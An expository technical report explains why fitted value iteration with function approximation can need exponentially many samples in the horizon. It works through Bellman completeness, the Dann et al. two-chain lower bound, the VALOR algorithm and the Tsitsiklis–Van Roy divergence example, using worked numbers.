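# Why fitted value iteration with function approximation can require exponentially many samples in the horizon

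## Fitted value iteration and the terms needed to judge its data needs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, such as the moves of a game or the stages of a medical treatment. Each decision brings an immediate reward and changes the situation for the next one, so a learner that considers only the immediate reward will often choose badly. Fitted value iteration (FVI) is a standard method for learning good decisions from data. It starts at the last decision, estimates the value of each possible situation there, and works backwards. At each earlier step, it fits a function to the observed reward plus its own estimate of the value of the next situation.

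Fitted value iteration turns a problem about long-run consequences into a series of ordinary regressions, but each regression is fitted to targets computed from the previous one. In some problems, a small error at the last step grows at every earlier step, and the number of samples the method needs then grows exponentially with the number of steps. Distinguishing this from other reasons learning can require many samples takes a few definitions, most of which a small example can illustrate.

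### A decision problem in three steps

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. In the finite-horizon version a run lasts a fixed number of steps H, the horizon, and the steps carry the numbers h = 1 to H. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state at every step. Its value function gives the average total reward still to come when the run stands in state s at step h:

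Vₕ(s) = E[ rₕ + rₕ₊₁ + … + r_H ]

Here E stands for the average over chance. The optimal value V⋆ₕ(s) is the largest value that any policy attains.

Suppose a workshop owns a machine for three days, and the machine is either good or worn. On days 1 and 2 the workshop either runs the machine, which earns 3, or services it, which earns nothing. Running a good machine leaves it worn with probability 1/2, and running a worn machine leaves it worn. Servicing keeps a good machine good and repairs a worn one with probability 1/2. On day 3 the workshop sells the machine for 10 if it is good and 2 if it is worn.

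We solve this by working backward from day 3, when the values are the prices, 10 and 2. On day 2 a good machine is worth 10 with service and 3 + (10 + 2)/2 = 9 with a run, so its value is 10. A worn machine is worth 6 with service and 3 + 2 = 5 with a run, so its value is 6. On day 1 a good machine is worth 10 with service and 3 + (10 + 6)/2 = 11 with a run.

| Optimal value | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
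|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Worn machine | 9 | 6 | 2 |

So the best policy runs the machine on the first day and services it on the second. Running it on both days yields only 10 on average. Each column of the table follows from the one to its right by the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V⋆ₕ(s) = maxₐ E[ r + V⋆ₕ₊₁(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state and the value after step H is zero. The calculation on the right-hand side is a Bellman backup. It makes sense for any function f, right or wrong, in place of V⋆ₕ₊₁, and the result then has the name Tₕf.

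Suppose the owner wrongly believes that a worn machine sells for 4. The backup then values a worn machine on day 2 at 7 instead of the correct 6, and a good machine on day 1 at 11.5 instead of 11. The error shrinks from 2 to 1 to 0.5. An exact backup takes averages and then a maximum, and neither operation can increase the largest error. Some problems also multiply rewards by a discount factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. For these problems, Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that a backup for a fixed policy multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Any growth of errors in FVI must therefore come from the fitting.

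### The algorithm and its relatives

Fitting becomes necessary when there are too many states for a table, as when the state is a camera image. The learner then chooses a function class Fₕ for each step, that is, a set of candidate value functions, and lets a regression pick one. Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, write the procedure with a separate set Πₕ of candidate policies and n samples from every state. Each sample records a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. The estimate for the imaginary step H + 1 is zero, and for h = H, H − 1, …, 1 the learner does two things:

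1. Policy improvement: πₕ is the policy in Πₕ that makes the average of r + fₕ₊₁(s′) largest, over samples with a = π(s).
2. Regression: fₕ is the function f in Fₕ that makes the average of ( f(s) − r − fₕ₊₁(s′) )² smallest, over samples with a = πₕ(s).

The quantity r + fₕ₊₁(s′) is a bootstrapped target because it adds the observed reward r to fₕ₊₁(s′), the estimate the learner has just fitted for step h+1.

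Fitted Q-iteration (FQI) does the same for pairs of a state and an action. The optimal value Q⋆ₕ(s, a) is the reward to expect from taking a now and acting optimally afterwards, so in the workshop Q⋆₁(good, run) = 11 and Q⋆₁(good, service) = 10. The finite-horizon version that Jamieson, in *Fitted Q-Iteration*, a University of Washington lecture, sets out needs a single line per step:

fₕ = the f in Fₕ that minimises the sum of ( f(s, a) − r − maxₐ′ fₕ₊₁(s′, a′) )²

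At the end, the learner chooses in each state the action with the largest fitted value. In practice, FVI and FQI differ in where they take the maximum. FVI has to average over next states for each action before it can compare actions, so it needs data on several actions from the same or similar states. FQI takes the maximum inside each sample, so it can learn from a log of past decisions in which every state occurs once. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) takes no maximum because it estimates the value of a fixed policy π, using the target r + fₕ₊₁(s′, π(s′)).

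Jamieson points out that each of the H regressions in FQI has unbiased targets. When the learner fits fₕ, fₕ₊₁ is fixed, and the average target for a given pair (s, a) is exactly the backup Tₕfₕ₊₁. If the learner uses fresh data at every step, fₕ₊₁ is also independent of the noise in the new sample. Any problem therefore comes from regressing toward the backup of an estimate rather than the backup of the true value function.

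The name fitted value iteration goes back at least to Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, who proved convergence for approximators such as k-nearest-neighbour, which predicts the value at a point by averaging the values at the closest data points. The proof treats the fitting step as a mapping that either expands or contracts the distance between functions, which already contains the idea of an error multiplier. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, combined the scheme with regression trees. They gave the name fitted Q-iteration to a procedure that Ernst and colleagues had described in an earlier paper. The first regression estimates the reward of a single step, and each later one extends the planning horizon by a step, so the number of iterations serves as H even in problems that never end.

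Ernst and colleagues also gave a condition under which the sequence of fits converges. Each prediction must be a weighted sum of the training targets, the absolute values of the weights must add up to one, and the weights must stay the same from one regression to the next. Nearest-neighbour averages and fixed partitions of the state space satisfy this condition. With such weights, the error in a prediction is at most the largest error in the targets. Least-squares fits of a straight line or a neural network do not have this guarantee.

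Deep reinforcement learning uses a looser form of the scheme. The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues used to play Atari video games in 2015, trains a neural network on bootstrapped targets from a slowly changing copy of the same network. Chen and Jiang (2019) explain in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that DQN is a stochastic approximation of FQI when the data come from other policies and the copy is updated slowly. DQN takes many small gradient steps where FQI solves each regression outright, so theorems about FQI are a guide to DQN's behaviour but do not apply to it directly.

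### What the data and the function class must supply

The sample complexity of a method is the number of samples n it needs to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best. This report concerns how n depends on the horizon H. Doubling the horizon from 20 to 40 steps quadruples n if n is proportional to H², but multiplies it by about a million if n is proportional to 2^H.

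Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a plain example of the exponential kind. Importance sampling estimates a policy's value from runs of another policy by reweighting whole runs, and the bound on its sample complexity is of the order

n ≈ (C_A)^H · V² · ln(1/δ) / ε²

where C_A is the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for an action and V is the largest possible total reward. If the data come from coin flips between two actions and the policy under evaluation always takes the same one, C_A is 2 and the first factor at H = 20 is 1,048,576. This happens even in a problem with a single state, where a modest dataset plainly holds enough information. Importance sampling pays for ignoring states. Methods that fit value functions use them, which is why theorists looked to such methods for an escape from the exponential. A proof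 that a method converges with unlimited data leaves the question open, since the factor 2^H disappears from view in the limit.

What must a function class contain for this escape to work? The obvious demand is realizability, meaning that the true value function is among the candidates:

V⋆ₕ ∈ Fₕ for every h (or Q⋆ₕ ∈ Fₕ, for FQI)

In ordinary regression and classification that is enough, because the target stays the same whatever the learner does and the learner can score every candidate on the data. With probability 1 − δ, a classifier's measured error rate on n examples differs from its true error rate by at most √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ), which is 0.043 for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. Replacing 2/δ with 2,000/δ makes the bound hold for a thousand candidates at once and raises the margin only to 0.073. If the truth is in the class, the best-scoring candidate predicts about as well as the truth.

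FVI violates the first of these premises. Its target at step h has average Tₕfₕ₊₁, but realizability guarantees only that TₕV⋆ₕ₊₁ is in the class. Since fₕ₊₁ comes from noisy data, it will rarely equal V⋆ₕ₊₁, so Tₕfₕ₊₁ may lie outside Fₕ. In the workshop, suppose the class for day 3 holds two candidate price lists, written as (good, worn): the true (10, 2) and a false (10, 4). The class for day 2 holds the true (10, 6) and a false (10, 7.5), so realizability holds on both days. If a few lucky sales lead the learner to choose (10, 4), the exact backup is (10, 7), which is not in the class, and the nearest member is (10, 7.5). The backup cuts the error in the worn price from 2 to 1, but the regression raises it to 1.5.

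Bellman completeness rules this out by requiring that every backup of a candidate is again a candidate:

Tₕf ∈ Fₕ for every f ∈ Fₕ₊₁

The condition includes realizability, because the first backup starts from the exact value zero after step H and each later one then starts from a true value function. The inherent Bellman error measures how far a class falls short of completeness:

max over f ∈ Fₕ₊₁ of ( min over g ∈ Fₕ of ‖g − Tₕf‖ )

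The double bars denote a distance between functions, usually the root of the average squared gap over the data. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025) defines completeness as zero inherent Bellman error. Jamieson squares the distance, so values from different sources may not be directly comparable. If the distance is the largest gap over states, the inherent Bellman error on day 2 in the workshop example is 0.5.

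Completeness is an awkward assumption because, as Chen and Jiang stress, adding functions to a class can destroy it, whereas adding functions can only help realizability, at worst requiring slightly more samples. In the workshop, the false price list (10, 4) destroyed completeness, and without it the day 2 class would contain every backup it needs. Completeness is also a strict condition. Chen and Jiang prove that a class that lumps states into groups and assigns one value per group and action is complete exactly when any two states in the same group have the same rewards and the same chances of moving into each other group. A full table of states is always complete, but a neural network's class is not, in general, guaranteed to be.

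The remaining requirement concerns the data. The concentrability coefficient C compares how often a policy visits a pair (s, a) at step h, dₕ(s, a), with that pair's share of the data, νₕ(s, a):

C = the largest value of dₕ(s, a) / νₕ(s, a) over all policies, steps and pairs

Suppose worn machines under service make up 5 per cent of the day 2 records. The policy that runs the machine and then services it reaches that pair half the time, so C is at least 0.5/0.05 = 10. In Chen and Jiang's bounds, the number of samples required grows in proportion to C. When completeness holds and C is moderate, FQI has polynomial guarantees.

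### Exploration and learning

A large C often comes from a difficulty unrelated to regression. Chen and Jiang use a tree with the same choice of actions at each of H steps, where every sequence of actions leads to a different leaf. All leaves give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except one, which gives it with probability 1/2 + ε. With two actions and 20 steps there are 1,048,576 leaves, and a learner has to sample nearly all of them to find the best one. However the data are spread, some leaf receives at most 1/1,048,576 of them, so C is at least 1,048,576. The function classes in the construction satisfy both realizability and completeness, so the fit does not cause the difficulty.

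The exploration problem is the difficulty of reaching the states that hold the information. The learning problem is how many samples a method needs once they come from every state that matters. To study the learning problem separately, a theorist can give the learner n samples from each state, as Dann and colleagues do, or a simulator (also called a generative model) that returns a reward and next state for any state-action pair the learner chooses. If a method still needs exponentially many samples in a problem with a few states per step, exploration cannot be the reason. Dann and colleagues give such an example, with two chains of states in which the fitted error doubles at each step.

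### Two kinds of lower bound

A lower bound is a proof that some number of samples is too few. An algorithm-specific lower bound covers one family of methods. It might show that FVI or its relatives need a great many samples on a certain problem, where another method may need few. An information-theoretic lower bound, like the one given by the tree in the previous paragraphs, covers every possible method. Such a bound must concern a set of problems, because on any single problem a method could ignore the data and output the right policy. The proof therefore has to show that each method fails on some problem in the set.

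Examples in which approximate dynamic programming diverges on a handful of states have been in the literature since the mid-1990s. Chen and Jiang class them as algorithm-specific and therefore insufficient to show that the problem itself is hard. With few states and ample samples from each, a learner can estimate the rewards and transition probabilities directly and solve the resulting model. In 2019, Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability and a small C are not enough for learners that see states only through the candidate functions' values, but they could not prove it. According to *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026), Foster and colleagues proved in 2022 that these two conditions alone are not enough for learning from a fixed dataset.

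A lower bound under realizability alone shows only that a learner needs some further condition. Completeness is one candidate among several, as Chen and Jiang had already noted. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025), for instance, avoids completeness by weighting the regression with estimated visit frequencies. The lower bound therefore does not support the claim in *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* that completeness is fundamental because polynomial sample complexity is out of reach without it.

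### How an error travels backwards

Whether FVI fails on a given problem comes down to a short piece of arithmetic. Let Eₕ be the size of the error in the fitted value at step h. Part of it comes from the step after, multiplied by some number k, the amplification factor, and part is new noise s from the finite sample at step h. In the worst case, where the errors all point the same way,

Eₕ = k · Eₕ₊₁ + s

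Nothing follows step H, so the error there is s. One step earlier it is ks + s, and at the first step it has become

E₁ = s · (1 + k + k² + … + k^(H−1))

Over a horizon of 20 steps, the errors add up to 20s when k = 1, but they compound to 1,048,575s when k = 2. Even k = 1.1 gives about 57s, and the total grows by roughly a tenth with each additional step. As the workshop showed, an exact backup has k of at most 1, so a larger k comes from the regression.

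The noise s shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data, and in general the number of samples needed grows with the square of the factor by which the error must fall. To reduce the error at the first of 20 steps to that of a single regression, a learner needs 400 times as many samples per step if k = 1, and about 1.1 trillion times as many if k = 2.

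## The 2018 lower bound: two chains of states and two candidate value functions

Theorem 45 of a 2018 paper by Dann and colleagues gives an example, small enough to work through by hand, in which the amplification factor is exactly 2 at every step. The theorem concerns FVI in their two-part form, policy improvement followed by regression, with n samples from every state. Dann and colleagues call any such method a Bellman backup algorithm, regardless of how it explores.

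The theorem runs as follows. For every horizon H and accuracy ε there is a decision problem with two states per step, together with a small class that contains the true value function and the best policy, such that a Bellman backup algorithm with

n < 4^H / (32ε²)

samples from every state returns, with probability at least 1/4, a policy that falls short of the best by at least ε.

### Two chains with a coin flip at the end

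A run begins in a start state with two actions, a and b. Action a leads into chain a and action b into chain b. Each chain has one state per step, and each of those states offers a single action, which moves the run to the next state of the same chain. The first decision is therefore the only real one. (The start state comes before step 1, so a run strictly has H + 1 steps, and H counts the steps on the chains.)

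Only the last state of each chain gives a reward. In chain a, the reward is 1 with probability 1/2 + ε and 0 otherwise. In chain b, it is 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Chain a therefore has value 1/2 + ε and chain b has value 1/2, so choosing b lowers the expected reward by ε. The theorem allows any ε between 0 and 1, but the construction works only for ε up to 1/2, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

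The function class holds two candidates. Both give the correct value, 1/2 + ε, to the start state and to every state of chain a. On chain b the true function gives 1/2 throughout, and the bad function gives

1/2 + ε/2^(h−1) at step h.

So the bad function is almost right at the end of chain b, and its overstatement doubles with each step towards the start. With ε = 0.1 and H = 4 the numbers for chain b are these:

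| Step | True function | Bad function | Midpoint | Target if the bad function won one step later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.5125 | 0.5125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5125 | 0.50625 | average of the coin flips |

The class is realizable because it contains the true value function. Data coverage is as good as possible, since the samples are spread evenly over the two states at each step, which gives a concentrability coefficient C of 2. Completeness fails because backing up the bad function from step 2 gives chain b a value of 0.55 at step 1, and neither candidate has that value there.

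### The proof

The first regression takes place at step H, where the only targets are the rewards. Let r̄ be the average of the n coin flips at the end of chain b. For a candidate that assigns the value g to that state, the average squared error is

(g − r̄)² + (the spread of the flips around r̄)

and the spread is the same for both candidates. The regression thus picks whichever candidate lies closer to r̄. The true function says 1/2 and the bad one 1/2 + ε/2^(H−1), so the bad function wins when r̄ is above the midpoint, 1/2 + ε/2^H. Chain a has no influence on the choice, because the candidates agree there.

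At step H − 1 there is no reward and no randomness, so every target on chain b equals the value that the learner has just fitted for the next state. If the learner chose the bad function at step h + 1, the target at step h is 1/2 + ε/2^h. The candidates at step h are 1/2 and 1/2 + ε/2^(h−1). The target is exactly halfway between them, so both fit equally well. If the learner breaks the tie by choosing the bad function, the error doubles from ε/2^h to ε/2^(h−1). The same thing happens at every step back to the first.

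At step 1 the learner then values chain b at 1/2 + ε, the same as chain a. The first actions are therefore tied as well, and a learner that chooses b loses ε.

It remains to find how often r̄ exceeds the midpoint. The average of n fair coin flips has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), so the midpoint lies

z = 2ε√n / 2^H

standard deviations above the mean. The normal approximation puts the chance of landing beyond it at no less than 1/2 − z/√(2π). If n is below 4^H/(32ε²), then √n is below 2^H/(√32 · ε), and z is below 2/√32, or about 0.354. The chance is then at least 0.36. Dann and colleagues use a cruder constant and settle for 1/4, so the statement has some room in it: by the normal approximation the failure probability stays above 1/4 until n is more than three times the threshold.

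In the example with H = 4 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 800. A learner with 799 samples per state selects the bad function if it gets at least 405 heads, which happens about 36 per cent of the time.

Samples from earlier states don't help this learner, because transitions on the chains are deterministic and give zero reward. A million samples from step 3 carry the same information as one. Only the coin flips at the end matter, and the learner must use them to determine whether the coin's bias is 1/2 or 1/2 + ε/2^(H−1), although nobody needs to know the bias that precisely.

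### How many samples that means

For ε = 0.1, the threshold is 3.3 million samples per state at H = 10 and 3.4 trillion at H = 20, because each additional step multiplies it by four. Below the threshold, the learner fails at least one time in four. Reducing the failure rate to 5 per cent, with ties still broken the wrong way, requires z to reach 1.645, or about 0.68 · 4^H/ε² samples.

| Horizon H | Theorem applies below (samples per state) | FVI succeeds 95% of the time (samples per state) | Regression on complete returns succeeds 95% of the time (runs) |
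|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,200 | 69,000 | 600 |
| 10 | 3.3 million | 71 million | 600 |
| 20 | 3.4 trillion | 74 trillion | 600 |

The last column shows the same learner, except that it plays each run to the end and fits the complete return, the total reward received from that state onwards, instead of a bootstrapped target. No regression then uses the result of another. At step 20 the learner still chooses almost at random between 0.5 and 0.5000002, but this does not affect step 1. At step 1 it chooses between 0.5 and 0.6, and it errs only if the average of its returns exceeds 0.55. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the probability of that is at most e^(−2n · 0.05²), which is 5 per cent at n = 599. By the normal approximation, about 270 runs would be enough for the same 5 per cent.

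A run from the first state of chain b takes H transitions, so at H = 20 the 600 runs use 12,000 transitions. The figure of 3.4 trillion is still more than a hundred million times larger.

One reason to bootstrap despite this gap is to reduce variance. When every step adds its own noise, the complete return accumulates all of it. *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning* (2026) finds that many rounds of short updates have lower variance than a single round of long ones using the same number of samples. The reduction comes from averaging over many different next states whose estimates are only weakly related. In the two-chain problem, every state has one successor, so there is nothing to average over, and the learner has the disadvantages of bootstrapping without this benefit. Bootstrapping would do better in a problem with many noisy steps and many successors.

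More recent guarantees also differ between the two kinds of target. In *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation*, the bound for a refinement step that regresses on full returns does not require completeness, while the bound for the bootstrapped version includes the inherent Bellman error.

Targets can also sum m observed rewards before adding an estimate of the rest. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes the range from full bootstrapping at m = 1 to complete returns when m is unlimited, and leaves open which length is most efficient because upper bounds alone cannot settle it. For the two chains with m = 2, the target at step h inherits the overstatement from step h + 2, which is a quarter of the bad function's overstatement at step h. The true function is then the closer candidate, so the example no longer works. A bad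 function whose overstatement doubles only every m steps restores the example, but it allows only H/m doublings, so the threshold becomes 4^(H/m)/(32ε²). For five-step targets at H = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is 800 samples. The threshold still grows exponentially in H, but at a much lower rate.

### Ties, repetition and the shape of the class

The proof needs the learner to break every tie in favour of the bad function, but the ties arise only because the growth factor is 2, and any smaller factor removes them. With a factor of 2 and H = 10, there are nine tied regressions and a tied first decision. If a fair coin settled each of them, the bad function would survive to the end with probability 1/1,024, because choosing the true function even once removes the error for good.

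Let the bad function overstate chain b by an amount that grows by a factor k per step towards the start. If the target at step h is too high by t, the candidates there are wrong by 0 and by kt. The target is at distance t from the truth and (k − 1)t from the bad function, so for any k between 1 and 2 the bad function is strictly closer. To remove the tie at the first decision as well, let the overstatement at step 1 be 1.1ε instead of ε, so that chain b looks strictly better than chain a. The calculation for the last step then gives a threshold of

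k^(2(H−1)) / (8 · 1.1² · ε²)

With k = 1.9 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 1.1 million samples per state at H = 10 and 400 billion at H = 20. No choice in the backward pass depends on how ties are broken, and the failure probability at the threshold is the same 36 per cent.

With a failure probability of this size, the learner could run the method several times. The method can pick the bad function only if the flips come out above average, so it succeeds at least half the time with any number of samples, even one. A learner that repeated it ten times on fresh data and tested each resulting policy with a few hundred complete runs would almost certainly find the good one, but it would be relying on complete returns to choose among the policies. Repetition also stops helping if the start state has ten inferior chains instead of one and the class contains every combination of true and overstated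 values for them, 1,024 functions in all. Minimizing squared error then sets the value of each chain separately, and with n at the theorem's threshold, the chance that at least one of the ten looks as good as chain a is about 99 per cent.

Suppose that at each step the regression may choose any function on the line segment between the true function and the bad one, instead of only the two endpoints. At step H the fitted value of chain b follows the average of the flips, but it can exceed the true value by at most ε/2^(H−1), the largest overstatement in the class. At every earlier step the target lies on the segment, so the regression reproduces it exactly and the error passes back unchanged. At H = 10 and ε = 0.1 the learner compares 0.6 for chain a with at most 0.5002 for chain b, so it chooses correctly after a single sample from each state.

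The single-sample figure is slightly optimistic, because the function class itself limits the error at the last step. If the regression could assign any number to chain b, that limit would disappear, and the learner would go wrong whenever the average of the flips reached 0.6. About 150 samples are enough to reduce the probability of this to 5 per cent, at any horizon.

Adding functions to the class thus removes the failure, even though the original class already contained the true value function. The reason is geometric. Let v be the true value function at a step, y the average target, and p the function that the regression selects, with distance measured as the root mean squared difference over the data. Since v is in the class, p is at least as close to y as v is. By the triangle inequality, the distance from p to v is at most twice the distance from y to v. A least-squares fit to a realizable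 class can therefore at most double the target's error in this distance, and the two-function class attains this bound.

In a convex class, one that contains the segment between any two of its members, the factor cannot exceed 1. If p were farther from v than y is, moving p slightly along the segment towards v would bring it closer to y, so p would not be the best fit. The doubling in Theorem 45 therefore requires a nonconvex class. Finite classes are nonconvex, and so in general are the classes that neural networks represent. Convexity alone does not prevent error growth, because the backup can increase this distance when many sampled transitions lead to states that are rare in the data, even though it never increases the largest error over all states.

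The segment is also Bellman complete on these two chains, since the backup of each function in it at step h + 1 lies in the segment at step h. Adding the right functions creates completeness here, although Chen and Jiang warn that adding functions can also destroy it.

Policy improvement plays no part in this failure. There are only two policies, and they differ in a single decision, which the learner makes after its value estimates have already gone wrong. Dann and colleagues call the policy step inconsequential. A learner that only estimates the value of the policy "take b" runs the same regressions and gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the theorem also applies to fitted Q-evaluation. The chains contain no maximum over actions, which people often suspect as the cause when value estimates are too high.

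Dann and colleagues add that similar conclusions hold for Q-functions and other loss functions. With absolute error instead of squared error, for instance, the two candidate functions still tie in the earlier regressions, and the last regression selects the bad function whenever more than half of the flips are heads. The probability of this stays close to one half however large n becomes.

### What the theorem rules out

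The difficulty comes from the learning rule, not the decision problem. Any method that keeps a table of the states and averages the rewards at the end of each chain finds the better action with a few hundred flips. For problems small enough to store in a table, with S states and A actions, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the order of the best possible number of runs as SAH³/ε². Increasing H from 10 to 20 multiplies that number by 8 and the threshold of Theorem 45 by about a million.

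Hiding the states from the learner does not strengthen the case for hardness. Chen and Jiang prove that a learner that sees each state only through the values the candidates assign to it still needs only polynomially many samples in the number of states and actions, provided the data cover every state and action evenly and the class is realizable. Their method merges states with identical values, then estimates a model of the resulting states and solves it. On the two chains it would not need to merge any, because the candidates disagree about b at every step and agree about a. In a footnote, Chen and Jiang cite Theorem 45 as a plainer example of an algorithm-specific result.

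A superficially similar construction in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) does give an information-theoretic lower bound. Its problems have 2H states in total, K actions and a realizable class, and every algorithm needs on the order of K^H/ε² runs. The learner cannot see which state it is in, the correct value depends on the whole history of a run, and the learner has to search K^H action sequences, as in Chen and Jiang's tree. None of this applies to the chains, where every state is visible and sampled.

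Dann and colleagues conclude that FVI-style learning rules "cannot avoid bias that propagates exponentially without further assumptions", whatever exploration scheme they use. They take this as a reason to impose a stronger condition than realizability, and at the end of the appendix they describe the theorem as an argument that such procedures need completeness-type conditions.

The first of these statements follows from the theorem. The second is true only if "necessity" means necessary for a guarantee that covers all classes. Suppose the bad function's overstatement on the same two chains grows by a factor of 3 per step instead of 2. The class is still incomplete, because backing up the bad function gives chain b an overstatement of t, while the candidates overstate by 0 and 3t. But the true function is now the closer of the two. Even if the regression selects the bad function at the last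 step, it selects the true one a step earlier, so for any H of at least 2 the learner picks the right action with one sample per state. FVI can therefore succeed with an incomplete class. The theorem rules out a polynomial sample-size guarantee from realizability and good data alone. It doesn't contradict the older polynomial guarantees, which assume completeness or add an error term for its violation.

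### A guarantee under completeness

Dann and colleagues propose policy-value completeness (their Assumption 9), which adds a requirement on the policy class to Bellman completeness. For every candidate value function g′ at step h + 1, the policy class at step h must contain the policy that picks the best action in every state when g′ gives the value of the next state. The two-chain problem meets this requirement, but Bellman completeness fails at steps 1 to H − 1.

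Under this assumption they prove that an algorithm built on the same two operations, policy improvement and regression on bootstrapped targets, needs only polynomially many samples. They use a setting introduced by Krishnamurthy and colleagues. The learner sees rich observations, such as images, and each comes from one of at most M hidden states per step. Each observation determines its hidden state, but the learner does not know the mapping. Each action leads from a given hidden state to exactly one next hidden state, so a learner can return to any hidden state by repeating the actions that led there.

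The algorithm explores sequences of actions by depth-first search. When it reaches a hidden state, it collects observations and checks whether any candidate value function has a noticeably different average on them than on some dataset it already holds. If none does, it treats the state as already covered and goes no deeper. It then fits policies and values backwards over the stored datasets. The error in the fitted average value at step h is at most H + 1 − h times a fixed quantity that shrinks with more data, so errors add across steps, whereas on the two chains they doubled at each step.

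In the theorem, the number of runs is of order M²K²H⁶/ε⁴, where K is the number of actions, but the calculation at the end of its proof gives M⁵K⁴H¹²/ε⁷. Both grow polynomially with the horizon H. Doubling H multiplies the first by 64 and the second by 4,096.

### VALOR and the use of stored values

The main algorithm of the 2018 paper, VALOR ("Values stored Locally for RL"), avoids the problem without assuming completeness. It works in the same setting of rich observations and deterministic hidden transitions, and it needs only realizability of the value function and the policy.

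For each hidden state it has explored, VALOR keeps a dataset and an estimate of the state's optimal value. It also keeps one number for each action, the estimated value of the state to which that action leads. To estimate the value of a new state, it finds the policy in the policy class that maximises the average of the observed reward plus the stored number for the chosen action, and it stores that maximum. VALOR does not regress onto the value class, so it never replaces an estimate with the nearest candidate. If the stored numbers for the next states are off by at most β, the new estimate is off by at most β plus the current step's sampling and optimisation errors, so the amplification factor is 1.

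On the two chains, once the search reaches the end of chain b, VALOR stores the average of the coin flips there and passes it back unchanged, step by step. At the first decision, it compares two averages that should be about 0.5 and 0.6.

VALOR uses the value class to avoid exploring the same hidden state twice. When a sequence of actions leads to a state, VALOR draws a few observations there and considers only the candidate functions that agree with every value it has already stored for that step. Among those, it finds the highest and lowest average predictions for the new observations. If the two nearly coincide, it takes their midpoint as the state's value and explores no further. Otherwise it explores the state in full. The true function is always among the candidates considered because its averages match the stored values, so the true value lies between the two extremes. Realizability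 is therefore enough, because false candidates can widen the gap and cause extra exploration but can't make a stored value wrong by more than the tolerance.

The weakness of this test is that all remaining candidates may happen to agree about a state VALOR has never explored. VALOR then has the correct value for that state but has not learned which action to take there. To detect this, it runs its finished policy and compares the actual return with the predicted one. If the return falls short, it explores along the paths the policy took and tries again.

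The resulting guarantee requires on the order of M³H⁸K/ε⁵ runs, times factors logarithmic in the sizes of the classes. This is polynomial, but the exponents are large. For M = K = 2, ε = 0.1 and H = 20, the expression gives about 4 × 10^16 before constants and logarithms. That is more than 3.4 trillion, the number of runs below which Theorem 45 applies to FVI, and the exponential expression overtakes the polynomial one only at about H = 29. An upper bound can be far larger than the number of runs an algorithm needs, so this comparison reflects the proof more than the algorithm. A variant that requires a good policy for each stored dataset separately, instead of the best average over all of them, lowers the order to MKH⁶/ε³, or about 260 billion for the same numbers.

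VALOR was also meant to make such learning computationally practical. The earlier algorithm of Krishnamurthy and colleagues has a sample bound of order MK²H⁶/ε³, again times a logarithmic factor, but it has to enumerate the class it searches, which is infeasible for classes of any useful size. VALOR needs only standard routines for cost-sensitive classification and linear programming.

Dann and colleagues give a third algorithm that is closer to regression on complete returns. It keeps a single near-optimal policy, estimates the value of an action by taking it and then following that policy to the end of the run, and revises the policy whenever it learns a new state. The value class must be realizable, and the policy class must satisfy a weaker form of completeness, in which it contains the best response at step h to every way of acting from step h + 1 onwards. The two-chain problem meets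 both conditions with the original two functions, because the class contains a best response for its only real decision. The guarantee is of order M³H³K/ε² runs, which at H = 20 and ε = 0.1 is about 13 million before constants and logarithms. FVI needs trillions of samples on the same problem.

All three algorithms depend on deterministic hidden transitions. If an action can lead to several hidden states at random, the learner cannot return to a particular one at will, so it cannot reliably collect the data behind a stored value. Dann and colleagues expect that local values will not carry over to that case. The only method they knew of in 2018 with a polynomial sample guarantee for random transitions was OLIVE, which searches for the most optimistic pair of policy and value function consistent with the data. They prove that OLIVE has no efficient implementation using their optimisation routines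 unless P = NP, because choosing its next policy can be NP-hard even when the states fit in a table.

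## One weight and two states: the Tsitsiklis–Van Roy example

The two-chain example stops working once the class contains every function between the true one and the bad one. *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) gives an older example in which the function class is a complete straight line, and therefore convex, but the error still grows at every fit.

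The problem has two states, x₁ and x₂, and no decisions. State x₁ always leads to x₂, and x₂ always leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so both states have a true value of zero. The function class has a single weight w and gives x₁ the value w and x₂ the value 2w, so w = 0 represents the true values exactly.

Suppose the current weight is w. Both states lead to x₂, which the current function values at 2w, so the bootstrapped target is 2γw for both. A regression that counts the two states equally picks the w_new that minimises

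(w_new − 2γw)² + (2w_new − 2γw)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w_new = 6γw, or

w_new = (6/5) · γ · w

For any discount factor γ above 5/6, the weight grows without limit from every starting value except zero. At γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 1.08, so a hundred rounds multiply the initial error by about 2,200. More data cannot help, because the calculation already uses the exact average targets and the exact best fit. Jiang and Xie restate the example as a proposition that FQE can diverge with infinite data, exact minimisation and a one-dimensional realizable class.

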